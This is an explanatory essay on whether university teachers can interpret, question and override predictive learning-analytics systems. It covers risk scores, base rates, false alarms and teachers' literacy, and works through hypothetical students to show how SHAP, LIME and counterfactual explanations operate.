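# Can university teachers interpret, question and override AI-driven learning analytics?

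## What learning analytics tells a university teacher

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students and their activity to understand and improve learning. Universities draw most of the data from systems they already run: the learning management system (the website where students open course materials, hand in work and post in forums), the gradebook and the student records. Lecturers, tutors and student advisers then see the results as charts, lists, coloured labels or messages. Some only report what students have done. Others estimate who will fail, withdraw or miss an assignment, and a few also recommend what staff should do.

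For fifteen years the field defined learning analytics as measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners in order to understand and "optimise" learning. The Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR) has now replaced this 2011 definition with one drafted by a task force. The new definition, set out in *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026), has interpretation and communication instead of measurement and reporting. It also requires insights that somebody can act on, in teaching as well as in learning. Under this definition, a dashboard that nobody can interpret does not count as learning analytics.

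### Describing, predicting, prescribing

Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, distinguish three forms of learning analytics and warn that staff behave differently with each. Descriptive learning analytics reports past activity. For example, a tutor at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, can open a line graph of a student's weekly clicks on the course website. Predictive learning analytics uses a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate a future outcome. On the same dashboard, a red, amber or green mark beside each student's name shows the model's prediction of whether they will submit the next assignment.

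SoLAR's *What is Learning Analytics?* describes prescriptive analytics as going further and recommending one or more choices. For example, the research system *EduRiskX* (2026) has a screen that shows the teacher which rule a student has triggered, such as no forum participation for four weeks running, the problem the system infers from it ("social isolation"), and a suggested intervention. The teacher then approves or adjusts the intervention.

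The three forms require different amounts of trust. A tutor who doubts a click graph can compare it with the logs. Nobody can check a prediction that way when it appears, because the exam has not taken place. A recommendation also depends on the suggested action helping, and McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, note that there is limited evidence that interventions prompted by these predictions reduce dropout. Some results are positive, though. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Hall and colleagues in which coaching informed by predictions helped community-college students stay enrolled, although the effect varied between groups.

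Predictive analytics is common in American universities, although the best recent figures come from a survey with a low response rate. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports answers from 130 of the 2,379 technology chiefs invited, a response rate of 6%, and institutions interested in such tools may have been more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 54% said that their institution uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, 55% that it forecasts enrolment and retention, and 17% that it makes no use of predictive analytics for student success. Early-alert systems were reported by 72%, but an alert can run on a simple rule without a predictive model. Prescriptive tools are rarer. An article sponsored by the software company Jenzabar and published by EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education,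 reported much less use of prescriptive than predictive analytics. The nearest categories in the 2026 survey are personalised advising (26%) and course recommendation (21%), both well below the 54% for identifying at-risk students.

### From activity log to coloured flag

Every prediction starts with someone choosing what to predict. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues, 2026) analysed a compulsory first-year mathematics course for business students at a German university. The analysis was done after the course had ended, and no staff acted on the results. In the first cohort, 78 of the 307 students who sat the exam failed, a base rate of 25%. The base rate is the share of all students who have the outcome being predicted. The following year, 80 of 323 failed, again 25%.

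The researchers had the model predict which students were "at risk", which they defined as getting a grade of 3.3 or worse (about a C-minus). They chose this threshold to include students who would barely pass and might also benefit from help. By this definition, 158 of the 307 students (51%) were at risk, twice the share who failed. A lecturer who took "at risk" to mean "going to fail" would therefore be wrong about half of the at-risk students even if the model made no mistakes. The model also leaves out many of the 636 enrolled students who took part in the study that year, because it covers only those who sat the exam on the first date.

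Moodle, a learning management system, comes with a dropout model that uses a different outcome. Moodle's *Students at risk of dropping out* defines a dropout as a student with no recorded activity in the last quarter of the course. A student who stays active until the final week and then fails the exam therefore does not count as a dropout.

The German model used six weekly indicators from the activity logs: the share of questions in the teaching videos that a student answered, the share answered correctly, how long before the deadline the student first opened the online exercise, the time spent on it, the share of its problems attempted, and the share solved. The researchers entered zero for missing records, arguing that a missing record indicates a lack of engagement with the material. This is reasonable for the online exercises, but the course also had paper worksheets, and a student who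 worked only from those would look idle.

Other institutions feed far more data into their models. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) spent four months in 2023 studying Centennial College, a public college in Ontario where one of them worked, and interviewed 33 people there. The college's early-alert model used school records, demographic information, and later grades and finances. One director described the policy as "everything we can find". For applicants who had not yet arrived, the most predictive combination was age, programme and the season in which they applied. The advising team could not explain why, so it could not work out what help to offer.

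Training is the step in which software compares the data on past students with their known results and works out how much weight each indicator deserves. It needs courses that have ended, since until then nobody knows who dropped out. In logistic regression, one of the plainer methods and the one behind the German pass at this problem, the model multiplies each of a new student's indicators by its weight, adds up the products to get a number z, and converts z into a probability:

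p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0 the probability is 50%, and when z is 2 it is about 88%. This probability is the student's risk score, the model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. Early in a term there is little data, so Schwerter and colleagues carried over what the model had learned from the previous year. In week 3 it missed 38% fewer at-risk students than a model that started afresh. It helped that the two cohorts had the same lecturer, materials and grading standards. Models often do worse on a new cohort, and a lecturer who has just redesigned a course has particular reason to wonder whether last year's weights still apply.

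A threshold turns the score into a flag, a warning that staff see when the score passes a chosen value. The German study used a threshold of 0.5. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), on a computing course, used 0.65 and reports finding 87% of the failing students. It favours detection on the grounds that missing a failing student is far worse than offering unnecessary support. *Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement in which students get a score from 0 to 100 based on logins, missing assignments, attendance and current average. Anyone at 60 or above appears on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser has 48 hours to write to them. Lowering the threshold to 40 could greatly increase the number of students flagged and the adviser's workload, even though the students themselves would be no different.

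The display then leaves out most of the detail. Centennial sorted its students into red, yellow and green, and advisers could see the colour but not the probability behind it. Two students in red might have had quite different probabilities, and a student in red might have had nearly the same probability as one in yellow.

### Who controls the steps

The people closest to the students usually control the fewest of these steps. On a purchased platform, according to McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, the vendor defines the outcome, chooses the inputs and builds the model, and the contract generally excludes the institution from this work. The institution supplies data and can set thresholds, and advisers act on the flags.

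Centennial ran its model in-house, but this did little to connect it to teaching. A single data scientist built the models with DataRobot, a commercial tool that fills in missing values, tries several algorithms and recommends one. The data scientist could not readily see how the tool worked, and could change the inputs and try again but not adjust the chosen algorithm. A director in the department that had commissioned the early-alert score said that their side owned the project while the data team owned "the mathematics". The faculty, who set the assignments and awarded the grades, had no part in the design. A professor who had worked there since 2014 had to guess when the researchers asked which data-driven systems the college used.

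Moodle's model is more open to inspection, though mostly to administrators. *Using analytics* explains that most models are switched off by default, and that a site administrator enables them, edits their indicators and evaluates their accuracy. Lecturers influence its predictions indirectly. The dropout model uses only activity inside Moodle, so it predicts poorly for courses that make little use of the platform. Wrong start or end dates also make its predictions unreliable. A tutor who teaches from other academics' materials has even less influence over the data the model uses.

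### A course of 400 students

In a hypothetical course of 400 students, 60 will fail if nobody intervenes. The model flags 80 students, including 40 of those 60. The other 40 flagged students would pass without intervention, and the model misses 20 students who would fail.

| | Will fail | Will pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

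Of the 400 students, 60 fail, a base rate of 15%. Of the model's 80 flags, 40 (50%) are correct. The model therefore flags 40 of the 60 failing students, or 67%. The other 20 are missed students, who fail without being flagged. The remaining 40 flags are false alarms, raised for students who would have passed anyway. The false-alarm rate is 40 out of the 340 students who would pass, or about 12%.

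These percentages are easy to mix up because two of them concern the same 40 false alarms. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the system wrongly flags only 12% of the students who would pass, while a tutor working down the list would find that half the students on it would pass. The flag is still informative, because a flagged student has a 50% chance of failing, compared with 15% for the course as a whole and about 6% (20 out of 320) for students without a flag.

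Overall accuracy is much less useful here. The model classifies 340 students (85%) correctly, 40 whom it flags and 300 whom it does not. A model that flagged nobody would also be correct for 340. The data scientist at Centennial would tell the researchers only that accuracy was "more than half" and that the model would be unusable below 60%. Even with an exact figure, an adviser could not have known how many reds were false alarms.

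The share of flags that are right also depends on how many students fail the course. Suppose the model still flags 67% of the students who fail and 12% of those who pass, but a quarter of the students fail, as in the German exam. Of 400 students, it would flag about 67 of the 100 who fail and about 35 of the 300 who pass, so about 65% of its flags would be right.

Lowering the threshold can only add names to the list. It may bring in some of the 20 missed students, and it will probably bring in more false alarms as well. Schwerter and colleagues, like the computing study, hold that missing a student is the worse error. That seems right when a flag leads to a friendly email. It is less obvious when advisers have few appointments to give, or when a student who is coping well learns that the college expected them to fail. (Readers who go to *Fairness Theatre* should know that it counts predicted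 success as the "positive" result, so its "false positive" is what the table above shows as a missed student.)

Flags are harder to score in real courses than in this one, because the table assumes that nobody acts on them. If a tutor helps a flagged student who then passes, the teacher cannot tell from the grade alone whether the flag was a false alarm or the help worked.

### How advice becomes a decision

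Most of these systems only advise. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* describes the usual pattern, in which support teams and teaching staff see the probabilities through dashboards and alerts, then decide whether to write to a student, phone them or wait. Yet the output can still determine what happens to a student, most easily when it does not flag them.

In the vendor-run arrangement that McConvey, Zhai and colleagues describe, students without a flag receive no proactive contact. In their composite case, based on earlier fieldwork, an adviser has forty flagged students and a month to see them. An international student in his first semester is struggling in his third language, but the model was trained on years in which most international students completed, so it rates him as likely to succeed. The adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the next term. She never decided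 against helping him, because he was never flagged for her to consider. Moodle's dropout model has the same gap by design, since it generates no notice for a student it predicts to be "not at risk", according to Moodle's *Analytics quick guide*. In the course of 400, the 20 missed students are among the 320 whom no one has been asked to look at.

A deadline such as the 48-hour rule leaves the adviser little to decide about students on the list beyond the wording of the message. Deference to the model can have a similar effect. Centennial's advising staff had long used their own informal signs of trouble, and the model's leading factors surprised them, but their director said that ten years of data were "hard to argue with".

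Whether a person or the system is really deciding therefore depends on what staff can do with an output. Interpreting it means being able to state correctly which outcome it predicts, for which student, and with what chance of error. Questioning it means asking whether it is right for this student or course and looking for evidence, even if the output turns out to be right. Overriding it means making a different decision about a particular student, such as ringing one of the 320 or leaving one of the 80 alone. Modifying the system means changing its data, threshold, rules or model so that later outputs differ.

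## What it takes to understand a prediction

Understanding learning analytics can mean any of five things: reading the display, grasping what the probability means, knowing why a student received a particular score, knowing how reliable the model is, and knowing what is causing the student's difficulty. A teacher can have any of these kinds of understanding without the next. For example, a tutor may correctly say that a red mark predicts failure without knowing why the student got it or whether the model is reliable.

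### One student on the list

Hana is one of the 80 flagged students in the hypothetical course of 400. In week 5, her tutor opens the dashboard and sees a red mark beside her name, a score of 60%, and a graph showing her weekly clicks falling.

To read the display, the tutor has to know what these marks stand for. Red means that a student is flagged as at risk of failing the course, rather than of missing the next assignment, and the graph shows clicks, not hours of study. The tutor can understand all of this and still conclude that Hana is going to fail.

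The tutor has to understand that the 60% describes a group. Of every 100 students with that score, about 60 are expected to fail and 40 to pass, and nothing on the screen shows whether Hana will be one of the 60. If the dashboard showed only the red mark, the best estimate of her risk would be the failure rate for the whole list, 40 out of 80, or 50%. A tutor who knows this will word an email to Hana more carefully, but cannot yet tell her what in her record led to the score.

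With logistic regression, the reason for a score is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the model begins from a value of −1.7, which on its own gives a probability of about 15%. Opening the online exercises only hours before the deadline adds 1.4, leaving most of the video questions unanswered adds 0.9, and solving most of the problems she attempts takes off 0.2:

z = −1.7 + 1.4 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.4

The formula turns 0.4 into 60%. This calculation accounts for Hana's score completely, but it would look just as orderly if the weights no longer fitted because they came from a cohort with different exercises. For models too complicated to lay out like this, methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate the contributions.

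A tutor needs results from many students to judge how reliable the model is. The tutor would want to know that 40 of the 80 flags were right, and whether the flags are as accurate for students like Hana. Suppose 20 of the 80 flagged students have jobs and do all their coursework on Sunday nights, and only 4 of them go on to fail, while 36 of the other 60 do. The flags are right 50% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time for the working students. If Hana has a job, her 60% is probably far too high even though the arithmetic behind it is correct, and nobody could discover that from her record alone.

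Even with those figures, a tutor does not know what is making the course hard for Hana. Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data 'complex and contested'* describes a paper by Elva Retnawati, a doctoral student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, who lists reasons why a student might look inactive: offline study, limited digital access, timetable clashes, mental health problems, or resistance to monitoring. Each needs a different response, and offline study may need none. The tutor cannot tell from the weights which reason applies, because an indicator can predict failure without causing it. Persuading Hana to open the exercises on Monday would lower her score whether or not she learned any more mathematics. Advisers at Centennial College had the same difficulty with their own model's leading factors.

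Conversely, a tutor who has learned from Hana that she works nights may know the cause but be unable to say what 60% means.

### Algorithmic literacy and the skills next to it

Algorithmic literacy is knowing enough about how a model produces its output, and how it goes wrong, to judge when to rely on it. In Hana's case, it means understanding the probability, the reasons for the score and the model's reliability, and knowing that none of these shows the cause. It does not require programming. A tutor needs to know that the model's weights come from data on earlier students, but not how to calculate them.

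Data literacy is broader. *University teachers' data literacy for pedagogical decision making*, a literature review, describes it as the skills teachers need to use learning analytics tools and base teaching decisions on data. A lecturer who notices that a gradebook average leaves out late submissions is using data literacy, even though no model is involved. Visualisation literacy, the skill of reading charts, is narrower and covers only what the display shows.

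General AI literacy covers AI tools of every kind, and many lecturers have probably gained most of theirs from using chatbots. Knowing that a chatbot can invent a reference is useful, but it doesn't help a lecturer interpret a base rate. Teaching expertise concerns the students and the subject. Someone who has taught first-year mathematics for ten years may know exactly where a student got stuck but never have heard of a false-alarm rate.

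A tutor can have all of these skills and still be unable to do anything about a bad flag. In *Questioning learning analytics*, Shibani, Knight and Buckingham Shum write about students who receive automated feedback on their essays. They define critical engagement with analytics as questioning it with an understanding of its limitations, together with the "analytical ability and agency to challenge its outcomes when necessary". Their definition includes agency as well as ability, and becoming more literate in analytics does not give a tutor that agency.

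### Testing for it

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test measures chart reading with 53 multiple-choice questions on common types of chart, allowing 40 seconds for each. Pozdniakov, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) gave it to university teachers in *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation*. For data literacy and general AI literacy, researchers use either tests with right answers or questionnaires in which people rate their own skills, which are easier to run. Teaching expertise is harder to score, so researchers often use years of experience as a proxy, or record teachers thinking aloud and classify what they notice.

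A test of algorithmic literacy could be built out of Hana's course:

- How many of the 80 flagged students would you expect to pass? (40.)
- A model that flags nobody is right about 85% of this class. Is it any use for finding students who need help? (No.)
- The lecturer moves the weekly exercises onto paper, and the software enters zero for missing records. What happens to the risk scores? (They rise, even for students who are working as hard as before.)
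- Would Hana's chances of passing improve if she logged in more often? (The model cannot tell you.)

Somebody who feels comfortable with dashboards could get all four wrong, and a self-rating would not show it. Pozdniakov and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Donohoe and Costello, who compared teachers' scores on the chart-reading test with their stated confidence in interpreting data and found that teachers often overestimated their ability. They also cite research by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which school teachers' belief in their own ability did not explain differences in how they used dashboards.

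That evidence is about charts and dashboards, so applying it to predictions is an inference, but the problem is probably worse with predictions. A tutor who misreads a bar chart can check the axis again, but Hana's result won't correct a tutor who takes 60% to mean "will fail", because passing and failing are both compatible with 60%. A tutor who has never met the idea of a base rate also has no reason to rate their own understanding lower for not knowing it.

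### What university teachers do with a dashboard

The chart-reading study took place at Monash University in Australia with 23 teachers. All of them had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 12 were doctoral students, so they were probably more comfortable with charts than most academics. In a simulated online class, each teacher used three dashboards that showed who was speaking in each Zoom group and how far the group had got with a shared document. They thought aloud while answering six questions on each dashboard and took the test online afterwards. Pozdniakov and colleagues divided them at the median into 12 teachers who had scored between 17 and 39 out of 53 and 11 who had scored between 40 and 48.

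The low scorers interpreted the dashboards less deeply. They made 86 statements that only described what was on the screen, compared with 34 from the high scorers. They made only 14 that weighed more than one explanation, compared with the high scorers' 31. They also relied more on colour and more often stayed within a single chart. Yet skill at reading charts was not significantly associated with answering correctly.

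With 23 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Five of the six questions had a correct answer that a teacher could work out from the screen, such as which group a tutor had spent the most time with. The sixth asked which groups might be having trouble with the activity, which is surely what a teacher opens such a dashboard to find out. The researchers had to leave it out of the accuracy analysis because it had no correct answer. The accuracy result is therefore about how well people read the display, and the dashboards made no predictions.

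A smaller observation from the same project may be more relevant to risk scores. When the researchers tested one of the dashboards with four teachers, some thought two of its charts used separate data, although both showed the same record of who had spoken. A teacher who makes this mistake counts one piece of evidence twice. Hana's tutor could easily do the same by treating the falling click graph as confirmation of the red mark, when the model has already used those clicks.

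In *The effects of visualisation literacy and data storytelling dashboards*, Liu, Pozdniakov and Martinez-Maldonado (2024) found that highlights and short explanatory texts can reduce the mental effort of using a dashboard, particularly for teachers who are weak at reading charts. Even with a simpler screen, the tutor would still have to interpret Hana's 60%.

More recent work looks at what teachers themselves bring to interpreting a dashboard. In *Exploring Instructors' Interpretation Patterns with Feedback Dashboards*, Lin and Chailis (2026) interviewed 13 instructors at the Singapore University of Social Sciences for 40 to 60 minutes each as they explored a dashboard and thought aloud. The dashboard showed students' ratings of the instructors' teaching, along with written comments sorted by theme and sentiment. All 13 instructors had used it before and had taught for at least five semesters.

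The researchers counted four types of knowledge in what the instructors said. Knowledge of the context, such as how a course was structured, came up 82 times and knowledge of the students 53 times. Pedagogical and statistical knowledge came up 20 times each. They also counted ten strategies:

| Strategy | Times used |
|---|---|
| Attributing a cause | 56 |
| Stating a personal view | 51 |
| Recalling past teaching | 48 |
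| Describing the data | 42 |
| Evaluating | 29 |
| Asking questions | 25 |
| Stating an intention or purpose | 19 |
| Taking another person's perspective | 14 |
| Comparing | 12 |
| Triangulating (checking one piece of evidence against another) | 6 |

The instructors gave 56 explanations and made six cross-checks, but they may not read risk scores the same way. If they did, the ratio would be worrying, because it is very easy to see a red mark and supply a story. In this study they were looking at comments on their own teaching, which anyone would want to explain. The interviewers also asked whether they were forming any hypotheses, and an instructor on a Zoom call with one dashboard open has little to check a hypothesis against. The counts also don't show whether the explanations were correct. The study does support the conclusion that experienced instructors read analytics mainly through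 what they already know about their courses and students. That knowledge is valuable for working out why Hana is struggling, but much less useful for judging a probability.

Discipline may matter too, but it is hard to tell from these two samples because the Monash teachers all came from technical fields and the Singapore paper does not break its counts down by subject. *Faculty perspectives on AI visualizations of student data*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), used a survey and interviews to study how faculty from varied disciplines make sense of visualised data from online discussions. Its abstract concludes that researchers need a more nuanced account of how data literacy and pedagogical literacy vary between instructors. It gives no sample size or comparison between disciplines, so it is not evidence that teachers in one discipline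 read dashboards better than those in another.

None of this gives a figure for how algorithmically literate university staff are. The nearest sector-wide number comes from Jisc, which provides digital services and advice to British universities and colleges. FE News' *Funding and staff capacity biggest barriers to digital transformation for UK universities* reports on Jisc's 2026 assessment of digital maturity. The 83 participating universities averaged 2.84 out of 5, and digital capability, including AI capability, had the lowest ratings of any area. But the universities rated themselves as institutions, on digital skills in general, so a university could score well because its staff use chatbots confidently.

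Neither that assessment nor the studies of dashboards include a performance-based measure of algorithmic literacy, in which lecturers see a risk score and have to say what follows from it. Claims that staff have or lack this literacy are therefore inferred from related skills. The inference that many lack it seems reasonable, given how little most of them learn about the models their institutions run.

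### How much understanding is enough

In October 2026, Jisc issued guidance on using AI to monitor student engagement and identify learners who may need support. It defines understanding a model as "being confident in its behaviour through validation and monitoring", as quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary of the same title, *The ethical application of AI in learning analytics*. Understanding need not include being able to read the model's internal workings. Validation here means comparing predictions with what happened to students whose results the model had not seen, and monitoring means continuing to check once the system is in use.

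This definition assumes in part that the decision to use a model should depend on how often it is right. That is hard to dispute, and nobody can work out a model's error rate from its weights alone. The tutor who had Hana's full arithmetic knew nothing about the 40 false alarms. But the error rate is also hard to check in practice. Successful help looks just like a false alarm, so monitoring results become harder to interpret as interventions improve. Validating the model on last year's students avoids this problem only if nobody was acting on flags then. An average can also hide a group like Hana's, for whom the list is right 20% of the time.

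The definition also assumes that seeing a model's internal workings would add little. This is fair for many models, since even specialists cannot follow every step, but a tutor can catch a mistake without following them all. Suppose the screen shows that Hana's score is high because she has recorded no exercise activity, and the tutor has a pile of her paper worksheets. The tutor knows at once that the prediction rests on bad data. Validation would have shown that half the flags are wrong, but not that hers was one of them.

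Before its 2026 update, Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics* gave the job of understanding and validating algorithms to "qualified staff", which in practice will seldom mean the tutor. This division of work is sensible, since most people rely on instruments that somebody else has calibrated, but it works only if tutors see the validation results. They can use the information that 40 of 80 flags were right last year, and far fewer among students with jobs. Hearing only that the model "has passed validation" gives them confidence without understanding, and Jisc's definition, at least as Downes quotes it, does not distinguish between the two.

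People who want more than a track record usually argue that a teacher who has to justify a decision to a student such as Hana needs reasons, which a track record does not provide.

How far teachers have to justify themselves depends on the decision. They need almost no justification for sending a friendly email to ask how the course is going, but they need a good one for advising a student to leave a programme, which Jisc's code allows for. Shibani and colleagues report Knox's argument that educators who cannot understand the analytics may still be obliged to act on the results, and liable if they do not. Teachers in that position have a strong claim to know what the score consists of.

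A track record of half the flags being right explains why the university pays attention to the system, but Hana would ask why it picked her, and the track record does not explain that. Morales Tirado, Mulholland and Fernandez (2024) drew on eleven existing frameworks to write one for responsible AI in university learning analytics. They list transparency and explainability as separate principles, which suggests that meeting one does not take care of the other. *Working with non human intelligence* (2020), a Jisc blog post from six years before the guidance, similarly accepts that finding out what a student must do to improve their predicted performance may call for products "that let us understand more".

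The weak premise is that the model's workings would supply the reasons a student is owed, when they would explain only the score. A tutor could accurately tell Hana that she was flagged for opening the exercises late, and she could fairly reply that she opens them late because of her job and does them well. *Stakeholder Responsibility for Building Trustworthy Learning* (2025) calls for learning analytics to be explainable in educational terms, with teachers remaining central. "You have missed two worksheets on integration, and the next topic depends on it" meets that standard, while a list of weights does not. The tutor can see which worksheets are missing by looking at Hana's work, without knowing anything about the model.

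So the two sides are partly answering different questions. When a flag only prompts a tutor to look at a student's work and get in touch, published error rates and a plain account of the data's gaps are probably enough, because the tutor bases any further decision on what they find. Jisc's definition suits that use well, provided the tutor receives the figures. It does not suit a university that gives its ten places for extra tutoring to the ten students with the highest scores, because the score alone then decides who gets help. The student ranked eleventh is entitled to ask what went into it.

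## How software explains a prediction

A university that wants its staff to know what went into a risk score can use a model simple enough to read, or keep a more complicated one and run an explanation method on it. An explanation method is software that reports which inputs contributed to a particular prediction, or which changes would alter it. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations appear most often in research on student data. All three explain the model's output without investigating causes of a student's difficulty outside the data.

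### Models that staff can read

A short rule list is the easiest model to read. A made-up one for predicting who will fail might look like this:

- If the student has handed in an assignment late and logs in fewer than three times a week, the risk is 50%.
- Otherwise, if the student has handed in an assignment late, the risk is 25%.
- Otherwise, the risk is 11%.

The software works down the list of rules and stops at the first one that fits. Marek, an invented student who was late with one assignment and logs in twice a week, gets a prediction of 50%. His tutor can see which rule produced that figure, and that Marek's good earlier grades made no difference because no rule uses grades.

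Lists built from real data are longer. *EduRiskX*, a research system that shows teachers which rule a student has triggered, has 120 rules with up to four conditions each. Its developers used software to search the records of past Open University students for combinations of conditions associated with being at risk. Each rule has a "confidence", the share of students meeting its conditions who really were at risk. The developers kept some rules with a confidence as low as 30% because they fitted educational theory. That is well above the 12% or so of all students who were at risk, but such a rule is still wrong about most of the students who trigger it. The system also uses a neural network, a model with far too many weights to read, which produces its own probability. A formula then combines this with the result from the rules. The rule on the teacher's screen therefore explains only part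 of the score, and the teacher can't tell from the rule how large that part is.

Logistic regression is also readable, as Hana's arithmetic showed, but it takes more explaining. The number z that the model adds up is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose that the model's average output is −1.7, or about 15%. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a formula for how far each input moves a student away from the average, assuming that the inputs are independent of one another:

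contribution = weight × (student's value − average value)

If each weekly login has a weight of −0.3 and the average student logs in five times, Marek's two logins contribute −0.3 × (2 − 5) = 0.9. If lateness has a weight of 1.375 and a fifth of all students were late, his late assignment contributes 1.375 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.1. His better-than-average grades subtract 0.3.

z = −1.7 + 0.9 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 0

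Marek's risk is therefore 50%. The contributions are in log-odds, so a tutor cannot read them as percentages. Adding 1.1 raises a student's risk from 15% to about 35%, or from 25% to 50%.

### Taking away the late assignment

Without the 1.1 for lateness, Marek's total would be −1.1, a risk of about 25%. A tutor could easily conclude that submitting on time would have halved his risk, and might tell him so.

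The calculation does not support this. A contribution of zero describes an average student, and the average includes the fifth of students who were late. A student who was on time has a contribution of 1.375 × (0 − 0.2), or −0.275. With that figure, Marek's total is −1.375 and his risk is about 20%.

Even the 20% is only a comparison between groups of past students. According to the model, students with logins and grades like Marek's failed much less often if they submitted on time. They may also have differed from the late students in ways that the university has no data on. If most of the late students worked long hours, the weight on lateness partly reflects those hours. The university could then give Marek an automatic extension, which would make his assignment count as on time and lower his score to 20%, even though he still worked the same hours and understood no more of the course.

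Submitting on time might help him, for instance by getting him feedback before the next topic, but the university cannot tell from the model's weights whether it does. To find out, it could offer help with planning to a randomly chosen half of the students who tend to be late, then compare the exam results of the two halves.

### SHAP

In a logistic regression without combined inputs, a late assignment adds the same amount to z whatever the student's other inputs are. In a neural network, the effect of lateness can depend on the student's logins, which makes it unclear how much of the score to attribute to each. Lundberg and Lee addressed this problem with SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players.

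Suppose that a neural network also gives Marek a log-odds of 0. SHAP needs the model's expected output when it has only some of his inputs:

| Inputs known | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 | 15% |
| Logins | −1.1 | 25% |
| Lateness | −0.9 | 29% |
| Grades | −2.0 | 12% |
| Logins and lateness | 0.3 | 57% |
| Logins and grades | −1.4 | 20% |
| Lateness and grades | −1.2 | 23% |
| All three | 0 | 50% |

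Lateness adds 0.8 if it comes in before the logins (from −1.7 to −0.9, for example) and 1.4 if it comes in after them (from −1.1 to 0.3). The second figure is larger because, in this model, the two signs together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. The three inputs can come in six orders, and lateness comes before logins in three of them. The SHAP value for lateness is the average over all six orders, which is 1.1. The same procedure gives 0.9 for the logins and −0.3 for the grades.

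The Shapley formula does this for any number of inputs n:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, S is a set of other inputs that are already known, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output given those inputs. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

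SHAP values always add up to the prediction. They are also consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that an input matters more, that input's SHAP value cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum, only Shapley values have both properties and assign zero to an absent input.

The number of sets doubles with every added input, so the software estimates the values from a sample of these sets. It usually also treats the inputs as independent when it fills in the unknown ones. It may therefore run the model on an impossible case, such as a student who never logged in but watched every video, and the output affects what a tutor sees about an actual student.

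### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that holds only near a particular student. For Marek, it works like this:

1. The software makes many artificial students by altering Marek's inputs.
2. It runs the original model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial students who are most like Marek.
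4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs.
5. It shows the tutor the weights of the simple model.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the student, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

Suppose LIME gives almost all the weight to artificial students who differ from Marek in one input. Removing the lateness lowers the network's output from 0 to −1.4, and removing the low logins lowers it from 0 to −1.2. LIME would therefore report about 1.4 for lateness and 1.2 for logins, where SHAP reports 1.1 and 0.9. Both results are valid, because SHAP splits the extra effect of the combination between the two inputs, while LIME counts it in full for each. But a tutor who added LIME's figures to the average of −1.7 would get 0.6, or a risk of 65%, when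 the network's prediction for Marek is 50%.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the original model is highly non-linear even for students similar to the one in question, no simple model may describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. They considered LIME fairly robust to its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The reasons shown to a tutor could therefore change between two runs on the same student.

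LIME can still expose a bad model, as in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' own examples. A model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism was 94% accurate on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure alone did not reveal this. A model that makes predictions about students could score just as well on test data while relying on an equally accidental pattern, such as which campus computer room a class had used.

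### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend it partly because the person receiving it need not understand the model at all. The software looks for an altered student x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

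The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to the desired output y′, and the software raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, is the distance between the real student and the altered one. The researchers calculate it by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between students, then adding up the results.

If the university flags students at 40%, the logistic regression's prediction for Marek has at least two counterfactuals. He would not have been flagged if he had submitted on time, which would have put his score at 20%, or if he had logged in four times a week instead of twice, which would have put it at 35%. Which change is smaller depends on how the software measures distance. It is too late for Marek to submit that assignment on time, but he can start logging in four times a week. As with Hana's exercises,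 though, a lower score need not mean that he has learned more.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method contains no model of causes. In one example, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, an unrestricted search produced the counterfactual that the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence that the model's output depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the output is independent of race, because it covers only one of the ways in which the output could have changed.

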